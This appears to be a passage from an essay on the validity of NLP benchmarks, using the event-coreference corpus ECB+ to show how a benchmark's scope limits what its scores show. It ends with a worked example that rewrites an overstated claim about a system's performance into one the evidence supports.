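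Even a written definition may not settle what the task is. Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues (2023), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, asked 46 researchers and engineers to rate how clearly and consistently the field defines eight language tasks, on a scale from 1 to 6. No task got a 6 from everyone. Participants rated coreference among the better-defined tasks, while their ratings for language inference ranged from 2 to 6. This is indirect evidence of disagreement, because the survey measured how much agreement participants perceived and didn't compare their own definitions. Most participants were academic researchers.

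Subramonian and colleagues distinguish disagreement about the task from disagreement about how well a benchmark measures it, which helps with disputes over event corpora. Researchers who want "the Kremlin" linked to "the Russian government" define the task differently from ECB+, and no removal test can show which definition is right. But both sides can agree that a corpus without publication dates is a poor test of time. A coverage gap therefore exists only relative to a stated definition, and the same corpus may have a different gap under another definition.

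Bowman and Dahl are more optimistic that benchmarks can be improved, but they too limit each task to a particular language variety and subject area. They concede that no one can prove a benchmark measures its task faithfully. Their practical standard is that a clear improvement on a good benchmark should bring a similar improvement on any other reasonable test of the same task in the same area. Researchers can check this with a second corpus. By that standard, ECB+ would fail as a test of event coreference in news generally if a system's gains on it did not carry over to other news corpora.

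Defenders of existing benchmarks can reply, largely correctly, that a partial test is sound if its makers declare its scope. A driving theory exam, for example, is a good exam even though it doesn't test driving itself. Bean and colleagues found that most makers of language-model benchmarks keep their claims within the definitions they give. FCC-T covers only football, which does no harm as long as users know about the restriction.

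But a declaration of scope usually names the subject matter, such as English news, and seldom the skills tested. ECB+ could not have been released with a warning that systems hardly need to compare times and places, because removal tests revealed this only years later. Other people also leave out the declaration when they quote the score. In 2021, Microsoft's DeBERTa model passed the human score on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, and the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI". Even an accurate declaration doesn't change what researchers work on. If ECB+ remains the main benchmark, they will keep improving the skills that raise scores on it. Declaring the scope is enough to report a score honestly, but researchers still need separate data for the neglected skills.

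### Rewriting a claim

Suppose a developer announces, "Our system understands news events and correctly resolves 88% of event coreference." The number is realistic, since Yao and colleagues reached a CoNLL F1 of 88.4 on ECB+, though they did not describe their result this way.

CoNLL F1 is not a percentage of correct answers. The system also did not have to find the events, because annotators had already marked the mentions. A reader who doesn't know the baseline would credit the system with all 88 points, though a rule that mainly matches verbs gets 76.5. The word "understands" suggests that the system compares participants, times and places, which ECB+ seldom requires. "News events" suggests any events in the news, but the corpus covers only 43 topics and hardly tests links between articles with different main events.

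The evidence supports this version: "The system scored 88.4 CoNLL F1 at grouping event mentions that annotators had already marked in ECB+, a collection of English news articles. A simple rule based mainly on matching verbs scores 76.5. The system is therefore better than the rule at recognising when mentions in this corpus describe the same event, whether because it handles varied wording, uses context, or both. The score does not show that the system can find events by itself, link articles about different main events, or tell similar events apart by their participants, time or place."
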